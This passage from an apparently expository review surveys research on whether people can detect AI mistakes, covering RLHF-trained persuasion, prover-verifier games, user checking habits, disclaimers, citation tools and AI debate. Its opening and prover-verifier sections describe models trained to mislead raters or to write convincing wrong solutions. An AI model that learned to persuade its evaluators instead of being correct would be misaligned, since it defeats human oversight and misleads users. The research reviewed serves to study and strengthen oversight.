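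These results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories to less than a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the stories. Neither model could usually tell which answer was right, so training could improve little except the model's arguments.

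Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models enough of the story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, its accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy did not return, so it seems to depend on details of the setup.

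The rerun covered only one of the three training setups and didn't include human evaluators. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because human raters often can't read everything relevant either. That is true of some rating work, but a model can't learn to answer correctly if it can't see the material the questions are about.

The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of training depends on whether the reward can track the truth. A model can earn such a reward effectively by giving correct answers, but when the reward can't track the truth, the model can only become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this, since a model they rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues'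 experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

### A score for explanations

*Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether a model's explanations help readers catch its mistakes. A rater first judges each answer without its explanation. The answers are then sorted into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. Next, raters judge the answers with the explanations. The score is their average accuracy across the four groups, with each group counting equally.

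Someone who accepts everything is always wrong about wrong answers and always right about right ones, so she scores

$$\frac{0+0+1+1}{4} = 0.5.$$

Someone who ignores the explanations and repeats her first judgments also scores 0.5, because she gets every answer wrong in the two groups where those judgments were wrong and every answer right in the other two. To score higher, she has to correct mistakes in the first two groups at a higher average rate than she makes new ones in the other two.

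Zhu and colleagues followed two model families with about 7 or 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) through training. The table shows the raters' accuracy for one of them, Tülu 3.1, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Answer | Rater's first judgment | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted it | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong | Rejected it | 0.872 | 0.824 |
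| Right | Rejected it | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Right | Accepted it | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Score | | 0.854 | 0.823 |

Preference training raised the share of problems the model solved from 66% to 82%. But its explanations became less useful for catching the remaining mistakes, especially those that had fooled the rater at first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made all the explanations more fluent, which removed clues that something was wrong.

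They conclude that training raises accuracy but leaves the score flat or lowers it. Their full results are more favourable to training. On all four sets of questions, the finished version of each model scored higher than its base version. Preference training itself lowered the score only on GSM8K and raised it slightly on the other three sets.

After preference training, raters' accuracy fell on wrong answers in 14 of the 16 groups and rose on right answers in 14 of 16. On average, with hard and easy groups weighted equally, raters accepted 76% of right answers after training, up from 69%, and 31% of wrong ones, up from 27%. In signal detection terms, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones ($d'$) barely changed, from 1.1 to 1.2, while their threshold for accepting an answer ($c$) fell from 0.05 to −0.10. So preference training mainly made the explanations more persuasive in general,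 and didn't make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart overall.

### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to catch?

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and found that the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest scores. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 solved 78% of the problems and scored 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 96% and scored 0.569. When the rater at first accepted a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, the explanation led to a correct judgment only 7% of the time.

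Llama 4 Maverick is an exception. It solved 90% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, and had the highest score of any model on it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size. Zhu and colleagues count Qwen3 among the larger, stronger models, but the version they used has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the weaker models.

A more basic problem is that better models make different mistakes. Suppose a weak model gets 40 problems wrong. Thirty are careless slips, which readers catch 80% of the time, and ten are subtle errors, which they catch 20% of the time. Readers catch 26 of the 40, or 65%. A stronger model makes only the ten subtle errors, with the same explanations. Readers now catch only 20% of its mistakes, even though its explanations are no worse and readers miss 8 mistakes instead of 14.

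Sorting answers by the rater's first judgment partly solves this problem, because it separates out the mistakes that a rater can spot from the answer alone. But among the mistakes that fool a rater at first, some will still be harder than others to find in an explanation. A fairer test would compare weak and strong models' explanations of the same wrong answer.

The scores of the strongest models also depend on very few mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used 200 questions from each set, so a model that is 98% accurate gets about four wrong, and those four answers determine half of its score. The answer key may be wrong on some of them, in which case the raters were right to accept the model's answers.

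AI models did nearly all the rating. In the check with people, 19 university students who had passed a maths test judged answers to 40 competition problems. They were right about 83.6% of the answers without explanations and 80.9% with them. By a rough calculation, the true effect of the explanations could be between a loss of 11 percentage points and a gain of 6. The students could probably work out many of the answers themselves, so they had less to gain from an explanation than someone who couldn't.

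The AI raters agreed with the students moderately well (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the students didn't compare models before and after preference training, or weak models with strong ones, so the study didn't test whether preference training or greater capability makes mistakes harder for people to catch. Explanations can also mislead AI raters, perhaps in different ways than they mislead people.

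### Rewriting the explanation

Zhu and colleagues then tried rewriting explanations without changing the answers. Making them more formal, simpler or more clearly divided into steps didn't reliably help, and all three changes lowered the score on GSM8K for every model they tested. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers in which the model was least confident didn't help much either, and adding them to every answer worked about as well. This is less encouraging than Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. Zhu and colleagues think the confidence of the models they tested was often a poor guide to whether their answers were right.

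Two methods did help, and both added outside information. For maths, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. Some of the gain came from making raters more suspicious in general. For Llama 3.1 on the competition problems, raters became about 11 points more accurate on wrong answers and 2 to 5 points less accurate on right ones.

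Comparing attempts didn't reliably help with factual questions. A model that has learned something false may repeat it in every attempt, whereas a slip in a calculation may not recur. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues split each explanation into separate claims, had a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) check them, and added visible notes to any claim it judged false or couldn't verify. The score rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

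Readers of the drug example had no way to find out whether the trials existed, and notes like these would give them one. But a note saying a claim is false doesn't let the reader check the claim herself. She has to trust the model that wrote the note, and if that model is more reliable than the first one, she might do better to ask it the question directly.

### Training explanations for a weaker checker

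Another option is to reward explanations that a less capable reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without such a reward, only to get grade-school maths problems right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Training for correctness alone therefore removes the incentive to fool raters but doesn't make explanations easy to check.

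They then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover plays one of two roles at random. In its "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earns one for wrong solutions that do so.
3. A new verifier trains on these solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the game repeats.

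The sneaky role distinguishes prover-verifier training from ordinary preference training. If the prover only had to be convincing, it could learn any trick that worked on the verifier. Here, the verifier is trained on wrong answers that use each trick and learns not to be convinced by it. The helpful prover then has to write solutions with features that wrong ones can't easily imitate. This resembles Sperber's claim that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant.

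Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the verifier in training was a small model, not people. They became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose flaws grew subtler. Kirchner and colleagues say, however, that this part of the human study had design flaws. The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, and failed when it was much smaller than that or as large as the prover.

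It also made the helpful prover less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model they trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution, keeping the same answer, so that a weaker model can check it. This system solved 56.9% of the test problems, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a single model trained in a version of the original game solved only 22.3%.

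The rewritten solutions may not be faithful, but this matters little if the reader can check the steps. However, Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check. Both games also need problems with known answers for training.

Most developers don't currently seem to reward this quality. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave parts of 12 models' reasoning traces to weaker models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness, although the third most accurate ranked first. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so this pattern can't be due to strong models making subtler mistakes. Reward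 models' scores for the traces were almost unrelated to how useful the traces were.

Useful traces also helped weak models tell right solutions from wrong ones in maths and, to a lesser extent, in logic. They didn't help with graduate-level science questions once the researchers controlled for trace length. Checking those answers requires facts that the weak models didn't have.

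## Do people check AI answers in everyday use, and do they learn to?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked people to judge an AI's answers, which reminded them to check in a way that nobody does in everyday use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs of checking in 489,283 exchanges from real conversations, each made up of an AI's answer and the user's next message. Nearly two thirds came from conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly. The rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers study their conversations.

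### How often people question an answer

Suppose an AI writes, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." Biswas and Lin call it checking when the user asks for evidence or confirmation ("Where does it say that?"), challenging when she disputes the answer or offers another one ("The notice says Monday"), and accepting when she carries on without doing either.

When an AI answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user went on to discuss it, the user checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time. This questioning would be of little use if users chose answers at random, and we can't tell whether they did better than that, because the study didn't establish which answers were wrong.

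The study could observe only what users typed. If someone looked up a claim in a textbook and then carried on, the study counted that as accepting the answer. It left out answers that got no reply, so it missed anyone who believed a wrong answer and closed the window. It counted "Are you sure?" as checking, though that question only produces more text from the same AI. A language model classified the replies. One person reviewed samples of its labels and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

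*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT on quizzes, takes into account whether the AI was right. In 46 attempts (14.6%), students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong. In 13 (4.1%), they followed an incorrect suggestion and got the answer wrong. The researchers concluded that students hadn't relied on ChatGPT too much, but that depends on how often it was wrong. Following 13 wrong suggestions would be serious overreliance if ChatGPT had made only 15, but not if it had made 100.

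### Which answers people question

About 31.9% of the answers in Biswas and Lin's study appealed to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% gave a web address. The 31.9% is probably too high, because software flagged these answers and a reviewer agreed with only about two thirds of a small sample of them. Correcting for this gives about 21%, still about 16 times the share with a web address. Some users may also have seen links that the saved conversations didn't preserve. Even so, many answers seem to have mentioned evidence without giving an easy way to find it.

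The table shows how features of an answer related to the user's reply. A value of 1.10 under "Checking" means that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the answer had that feature, after adjustment for things such as topic, length and the AI model. (The figures for web addresses come from a simpler analysis that adjusts for the platform but not the exact model.)

| Feature of the AI's answer | Checking | Challenging |
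|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Appeal to authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Most of the features were associated with more checking and more challenging. These two associations differed by a statistically clear margin only for expressions of uncertainty, and the difference was small. It was larger in conversations about technical problems, where expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more checking and with less challenging.

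These are correlations, and in some cases the user's behaviour may have shaped the answer. For example, an AI may include a web address because a sceptical user has just asked for one, and that user is likely to keep asking questions. Appeals to authority were associated with slightly more questioning, which gives some reason to doubt that people stop questioning an AI as soon as it sounds authoritative. But the features of an answer predicted what users did next poorly, and the topic, purpose and stage of the conversation predicted it somewhat better.

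Users questioned far more answers in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. If users had questioned answers at the average rate of 28.7% in every conversation, fewer than 3% of conversations would have reached that level by chance. More of the conversations in this top tenth involved technical help or information-seeking than writing.

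Users were also about 25 percentage points more likely to challenge an answer if they had challenged the previous one than if they had accepted it. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation, about 18 points of this difference remained. So only a small part of the difference comes from one challenge leading to another. The rest comes from some conversations containing more challenges overall, perhaps because the user is sceptical or the AI keeps getting things wrong.

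### Are sophisticated users easier to mislead?

Maynard speculates that cognitively sophisticated users may be more vulnerable to AI than others. This might happen because they can follow complicated arguments, including bad ones, and because those who often catch other people's mistakes may be too sure that they would catch an AI's.

Some of Jones and colleagues' results bear on this idea, though they didn't set out to test it. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting the AI. Those who claimed expertise in probability were slightly easier to persuade on probability questions (p = 0.036). That fits Maynard's speculation, but it could easily be chance, because the researchers tested three fields and found no overall effect.

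Being confident in the right answer did help people resist the AI. Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI could talk 82% of people out of a right answer they were 50% confident in, and 60% out of one they were 90% confident in. General knowledge of a subject may therefore protect people less than knowing the answer to the particular question.

People who enjoy effortful thinking were also harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation higher they scored on a questionnaire. This counts against Maynard's speculation if "sophisticated" means inclined to think hard. But the analysis combined true and false claims, so these people may have resisted good arguments as well as bad ones.

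Evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people from bad AI advice. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Marcus Kubsch cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which people with little expertise in a task followed AI advice more and relied on it too much when it was wrong. He also cites Dogru and Krämer's finding that experts trust AI less and discount even sound advice, which suggests that they need more convincing before they accept an answer. But *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports that experts could be more susceptible than beginners to misleading AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. So far, there is little evidence that experts are more vulnerable in general.

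### Does using AI weaken critical thinking?

Even people who are good at checking AI answers might lose the skill if they let AI do their thinking. In a 2025 survey, *AI Tools in Society*, Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. He linked this to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool.

The correlation could arise even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. Suppose half the people in a survey enjoy hard problems, score 70 on a test of critical thinking and use AI once a week. The other half dislike hard problems, score 50 and use AI every day. The daily users will score 20 points lower, even though AI changed nobody's score. Age or education could also affect both how much people use AI and how they think. Kubsch mentions another result from Gerlich, that people with more schooling are substantially more likely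 to verify AI answers before accepting them. They may have learned to check claims long before they used AI.

Experiments avoid this problem by controlling who gets the AI. Kubsch describes one by Bastani and colleagues, in which students practised maths with an AI that gave them answers. They did well in practice, but on a later exam without AI they scored lower than students who had practised without it. Students whose AI tutor withheld answers did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI. This is better evidence that relying on AI can reduce learning, though an exam in one subject doesn't measure critical thinking in general.

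Bastani and colleagues also found direct evidence that students weren't checking. The AI that gave answers solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, and students copied its mistakes. Its arithmetic errors hurt their practice scores as much as its logical errors did. Arithmetic errors should have been fairly easy to catch, so we would expect them to have done less damage if students had been reading the solutions carefully.

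### Do people learn from an AI's mistakes?

People can learn how far to trust an AI if they quickly find out when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was in each answer, guessed whether the answer was right, and then learned whether they had guessed correctly. They got better at this even when higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. But they had no explanation to distract them from the pattern.

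Feedback doesn't always change people's stated expectations of an AI. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did 30 tasks with an AI's help, covering grammar, travel planning and questions about images. (This is Shreyan Biswas. Ahana Biswas wrote the study of real conversations.) After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate didn't change.

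To judge how much people should have changed their estimates, the researchers used a version of Bayes' rule:

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + n_r}{S + n_r + n_w}.$$

Here $p_0$ is a person's initial estimate, $S$ is the number of observations she treats it as worth, and $n_r$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers she has seen since. If she starts at 70% and treats this as worth ten observations, one wrong answer should lower her estimate to 64%, while one right answer should instead raise it to 73%.

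On average, estimates moved about half as far as the rule implied, mostly because some didn't change at all. Those that did change moved about as far as the rule implied. The unchanged estimates don't prove that people ignored the feedback, since someone who thinks the AI has become 3 points more reliable may not bother to move a slider. Estimates were more likely to change when the outcome was more surprising, as we would expect if people don't report small changes.

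Without feedback, people may not learn even from an AI's mistakes that they seem to notice. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants first had four conversations about questions they had felt very sure they could answer. When the AI disagreed with them, one that was always right persuaded them 83% of the time and one that was always wrong persuaded them 53% of the time, so they resisted many of the false claims. But on a final question that they were unsure about, they accepted 90% of the answers from the AI that had always been right and 89% from the one that had always been wrong.

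Sperber and colleagues' theory predicts that a speaker who keeps making unbelievable claims will lose trust, but here the AI kept its influence. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Nearly everyone accepted the AI's answer to the last question, so the final result could also reflect how little people knew about that question. But without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference even when people felt sure about the last question.

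Even with feedback, an AI's bad record protected people only partly. After participants had learned that an AI was wrong four times out of four, it still persuaded them 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They were also about equally inclined to blame honest mistakes and deliberate deception, when the researchers had told the AI to argue for wrong answers. The source check is supposed to cover both competence and honesty, but these participants couldn't tell which of the two the AI lacked.

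Some workers get useful feedback as part of their job. Kubsch describes customer service workers who used an AI's suggestions and could see at once how customers responded. During AI outages, the workers still did better than they had before they started using it, especially those who had followed its suggestions most closely. Someone who asks an AI about history or nutrition usually gets no such feedback.

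### Can people learn to check in a classroom?

Schools could teach people to check instead of leaving them to learn from experience. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models work and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging and improving prompts (the instructions a user gives an AI). Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop, used AI to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

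Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct, and their own final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20). But there was only weak evidence that they had become better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones ($d'$ was 0.53 against 0.28, p = 0.15).

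The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, so the study is better evidence that pupils can learn to notice inadequate answers than to catch plausible false ones. Puppart and Aru, whose study Clerc and colleagues cite, found that a short course didn't reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

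People's own accounts of what they have learned are a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their understanding of AI higher than a control group rated theirs. But in Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' scores on questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking were almost unrelated to how well they did on the science problems. *Are You Sure?* reports that people with bad experiences of AI described themselves as more cautious but were just as confident that they could spot problems.

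### Vigilance as a habit

Developers can build prompts into an interface to make people stop and think, but these only work while people use that interface. Kubsch therefore argues that lasting protection has to come from people's own habits. A school might provide an excellent AI tutor, but it can't design every AI its pupils will use, and companies build many of those to hold people's attention.

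He illustrates the habit with a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. Suppose the AI answers that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so some of its energy dissipates. This sounds like physics but is wrong, because gravity returns all of that energy on the way down. The ball loses energy as heat and sound when it hits the floor.

A student who doesn't know that energy is conserved has little chance of catching the mistake. Another student may know enough physics to feel that something doesn't fit, but still accept the answer because it sounds expert. Teaching her more physics may not help if she doesn't use what she already knows. Kubsch thinks she needs the habit of acting on that feeling, by working out what is wrong or asking someone who can.

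She could ask a second AI to check the answer, but she would then have to decide whether to believe the second AI. Kubsch thinks people can hand over a lot of work to AI, including some of the checking, as long as they make the final judgment themselves.

He proposes building the habit by having students evaluate the AI's answers from the start, with a lot of help. A teacher or program would show them where to look and supply facts they lack, then gradually withdraw this help. The AI's answers would include planned mistakes, so the teacher would know what students should have caught.

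Critics of this approach could say that it makes individuals responsible for a problem that AI companies create. Kubsch accepts that regulation could reduce errors and make wrong answers sound less convincing. He replies that schools can't change how companies train their models, and that people will still need to judge the errors that remain. A more practical difficulty is that students may lose the habit of checking after they leave school if they rarely find out what it has saved them from. The same lack of feedback makes it hard to learn from an AI's mistakes.

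Kubsch says nobody has yet tested whether students taught this way would keep checking after the help ends. He suggests giving students ordinary science work with an AI and planting errors that each student knows enough to catch, without asking anyone to look for them. A student who missed an error probably hadn't used her knowledge. The test couldn't show what she would do with a claim beyond her knowledge, when the sensible response is to look elsewhere or leave the question open.

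## Which ways of explaining help people check?

Habits of checking take a long time to build, so many researchers have instead tried changing what the AI shows people. Some designs add information about how reliable the answer is, which helps with the source check. Others give people something to test the answer against, or make them think before they can accept it. The better test of a design is whether it raises sensitivity ($d'$). Researchers often count a design as a success if people accept fewer wrong answers, but people who had only become more suspicious would also do that, and they would accept fewer right answers too.

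### Wording that expresses doubt

The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people use it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time, and on those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. They relied on "I would answer it's" as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's" (68%). People therefore seem to treat an answer that doesn't state a confidence level as fairly confident.

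Expressions of doubt can raise $d'$ even if readers check nothing, provided that the AI expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Suppose 20 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong, and it expresses doubt about 30 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones. If readers rely on the AI to tell them when to doubt it, and accept 4% of the doubtful answers and 92% of the others, they will accept about 76% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.3. If the AI had expressed doubt about 30 answers at random, the same readers would have accepted right and wrong answers equally often, and their $d'$ would have been zero.

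Steyvers and colleagues got good results by matching the wording to the model's confidence, but Zhu and colleagues did not, because their models were often confident and wrong.

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The rise in accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that people got better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, because following an unreliable AI less often can also raise accuracy.

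Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for designers, recommends expressing doubt in the first person. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises testing them with the system's users.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

A disclaimer is easier to add than doubt matched to each answer, because it can be the same every time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate designs. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. For each question, they answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

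One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. Another saw the same advice followed by a fixed sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth read an argument that supported an answer without stating it.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions after first giving a different one. The values of $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from the published rates.

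| Version of the advice | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

The disclaimer did best, since it was the only version with which people took more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. But the evidence is thin. Bo and colleagues' test of the ratio between the two rates only just reached significance (p = 0.04), and a rough 95% interval for the gain in $d'$ runs from −0.1 to 1.0.

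Because the disclaimer was the same for right and wrong advice, it couldn't have shown people which advice to doubt. If it helped, it presumably made them read the arguments more carefully. It didn't help with the jars. If we count people as following the advice when they moved more than halfway towards it, their $d'$ was 0.57 with the disclaimer and 0.56 without it. This might be because people can find a flaw in a logical argument by reading it carefully, but can't use careful reading to see the beans hidden in the middle of a jar.

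People might also learn to ignore the disclaimer if they see it every day, as Bo and colleagues warn. Half the participants finished in under ten minutes and saw it only four times.

Highlighting mostly made people warier. Compared with ordinary advice, it lowered the share who switched to the AI's answer by 14 percentage points when the AI was right and by 18 when it was wrong. Highlighting therefore helps overall only if the AI is wrong in more than about 44% of the cases where it disagrees with the reader. Even that threshold is too favorable to highlighting, because a reader who rejects wrong advice may keep a wrong answer of her own.

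One problem is that an improbable word isn't necessarily part of a doubtful claim. A model choosing between "infers" and "concludes" may give each a fairly low probability, though either would be correct. Participants who saw highlighted words also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

### Records of past accuracy

An AI's track record could give readers better information than a disclaimer if it showed accuracy separately for each kind of question. Suppose an AI has been right about 95% of historical dates and 60% of court cases. In 100 answers of each kind, we would expect 5 wrong dates and 40 wrong answers about cases. A reader who checks only the answers about court cases will look at 40 of the 45 mistakes by checking half the answers. She couldn't have known where to look from an overall accuracy of 77.5%.

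Such a record would also give people the kind of feedback that made them more careful in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Most of the work falls to whoever compiles the record, because they have to find out which answers were right. That is easy for dates but much harder for advice about a career or a marriage. The record may also no longer apply when the developer changes the model.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

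The experiment with the AI called Theta makes cited sources one of the best-supported aids to the argument check. But an ordinary citation may support only part of a sentence, and it can't show what the AI left out.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that addresses both problems. It splits an AI's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims, then matches them. The reader can see which of the AI's claims have no support in the papers and which of the papers' claims the AI omitted. Showing omissions could be valuable because Park and colleagues found that people are bad at noticing missing steps.

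Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that linked to passages in the papers. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 versus 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they kept about as much of the AI's text (an average of 0.75 versus 0.73, where 1 means they changed nothing).

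Some participants' comments suggest that they had doubts but no time to act on them. The researchers had suggested spending about 20 minutes on each text, and the system was slow. One participant wrote that the time limit made them rely on the AI more. Another hadn't read any of the papers and assumed the AI was "close enough to complete the task at hand".

The amount of editing is also a crude measure of reliance, because someone who corrected the one false number in a text would score almost the same as someone who accepted everything. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't report whether the edits removed errors, so the experiment can't show whether PaperTrail raised $d'$. It does show that lower trust needn't lead people to change more of an AI's text.

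Participants also found PaperTrail less usable than the simpler interface, and some complained of clutter on a laptop screen. Readers have to trust the software that extracts the claims, too. In one test, it found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked, so readers could fail to notice some omissions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing simple links by default and the full comparison only for complex or controversial questions.

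### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision aids should stop recommending answers. A person would name the options she was considering, and the AI would give her evidence for and against each one. She could accept or reject a recommendation without thinking it through, but she would have to think about the evidence to use it. Without a recommendation, she would also be less likely to judge everything by whether it fits an answer she has already been given.

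Bo and colleagues tested part of this idea with advice that left the answer unstated. On the logic questions, $d'$ rose from 0.26 to 0.53, but the acceptance threshold rose too, and the improvement in the ratio between right and wrong switches was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The design failed on the jars, where the advice gave every step of a calculation except the last, which participants had to do themselves. They moved more than halfway towards good estimates as often as towards bad ones (45%), so $d'$ was zero. They also spent much longer on the advice.

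But their advice still argued for only one answer. Presenting arguments on both sides has had more promising results, though the experiments were small. Palod and colleagues' participants were somewhat better at judging answers after reading arguments for and against them, and Cohen and colleagues' students did well with an AI that commented on every option. Both groups also saw the AI's own answer, so the gains may come from hearing about the alternatives, and withholding the recommendation may add more work than benefit.

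### Questions instead of assertions

An AI can also ask a question where it would otherwise have stated a conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 210 people, who had to judge whether statements were logically valid. Suppose someone reads that a city should ban cars from its centre because a neighbouring city did so and its shops are doing well. An ordinary AI explanation would point out that the shops may be doing well for another reason. A questioning AI would ask, "If the shops are doing well after the ban, does it follow that the ban helped them?" (The example is invented.)

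People were better at recognising logically flawed statements when the AI asked questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, questions also made people more inclined to look for further information. In the Theta experiment, by contrast, explanations made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions.

The reported improvement is for flawed statements. A question can also hint that something is wrong, and people who always took the hint would catch more flaws but reject more sound statements. To tell whether the questions improved people's judgment or only made them more suspicious, we would need to know how they judged the sound statements.

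A well-chosen question could also help the reader notice something they would otherwise have missed. In the drug example, the AI could ask whether the three trials were large enough to detect a rare side effect. But an AI that has overlooked a problem is unlikely to ask about it.

### Debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides between them. If one AI leaves something out, the other has a reason to mention it. Debate also has an advantage as a test, because both answers have an equally capable advocate. Accepting arguments too easily doesn't help, so a person who gets more questions right must have become better at telling the two answers apart.

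*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with non-experts on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again.

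After the debate, 57.6% chose the right answer, up from 41.3% (p = 0.028). In another group, a single AI argued for one of the two answers, and that answer was as likely to be wrong as right. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point gain is probably larger than the debate's real effect. People choosing at random would be right half the time, so the debate group's 41.3% accuracy before the debate looks partly like bad luck, and some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it with other people or with AIs. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

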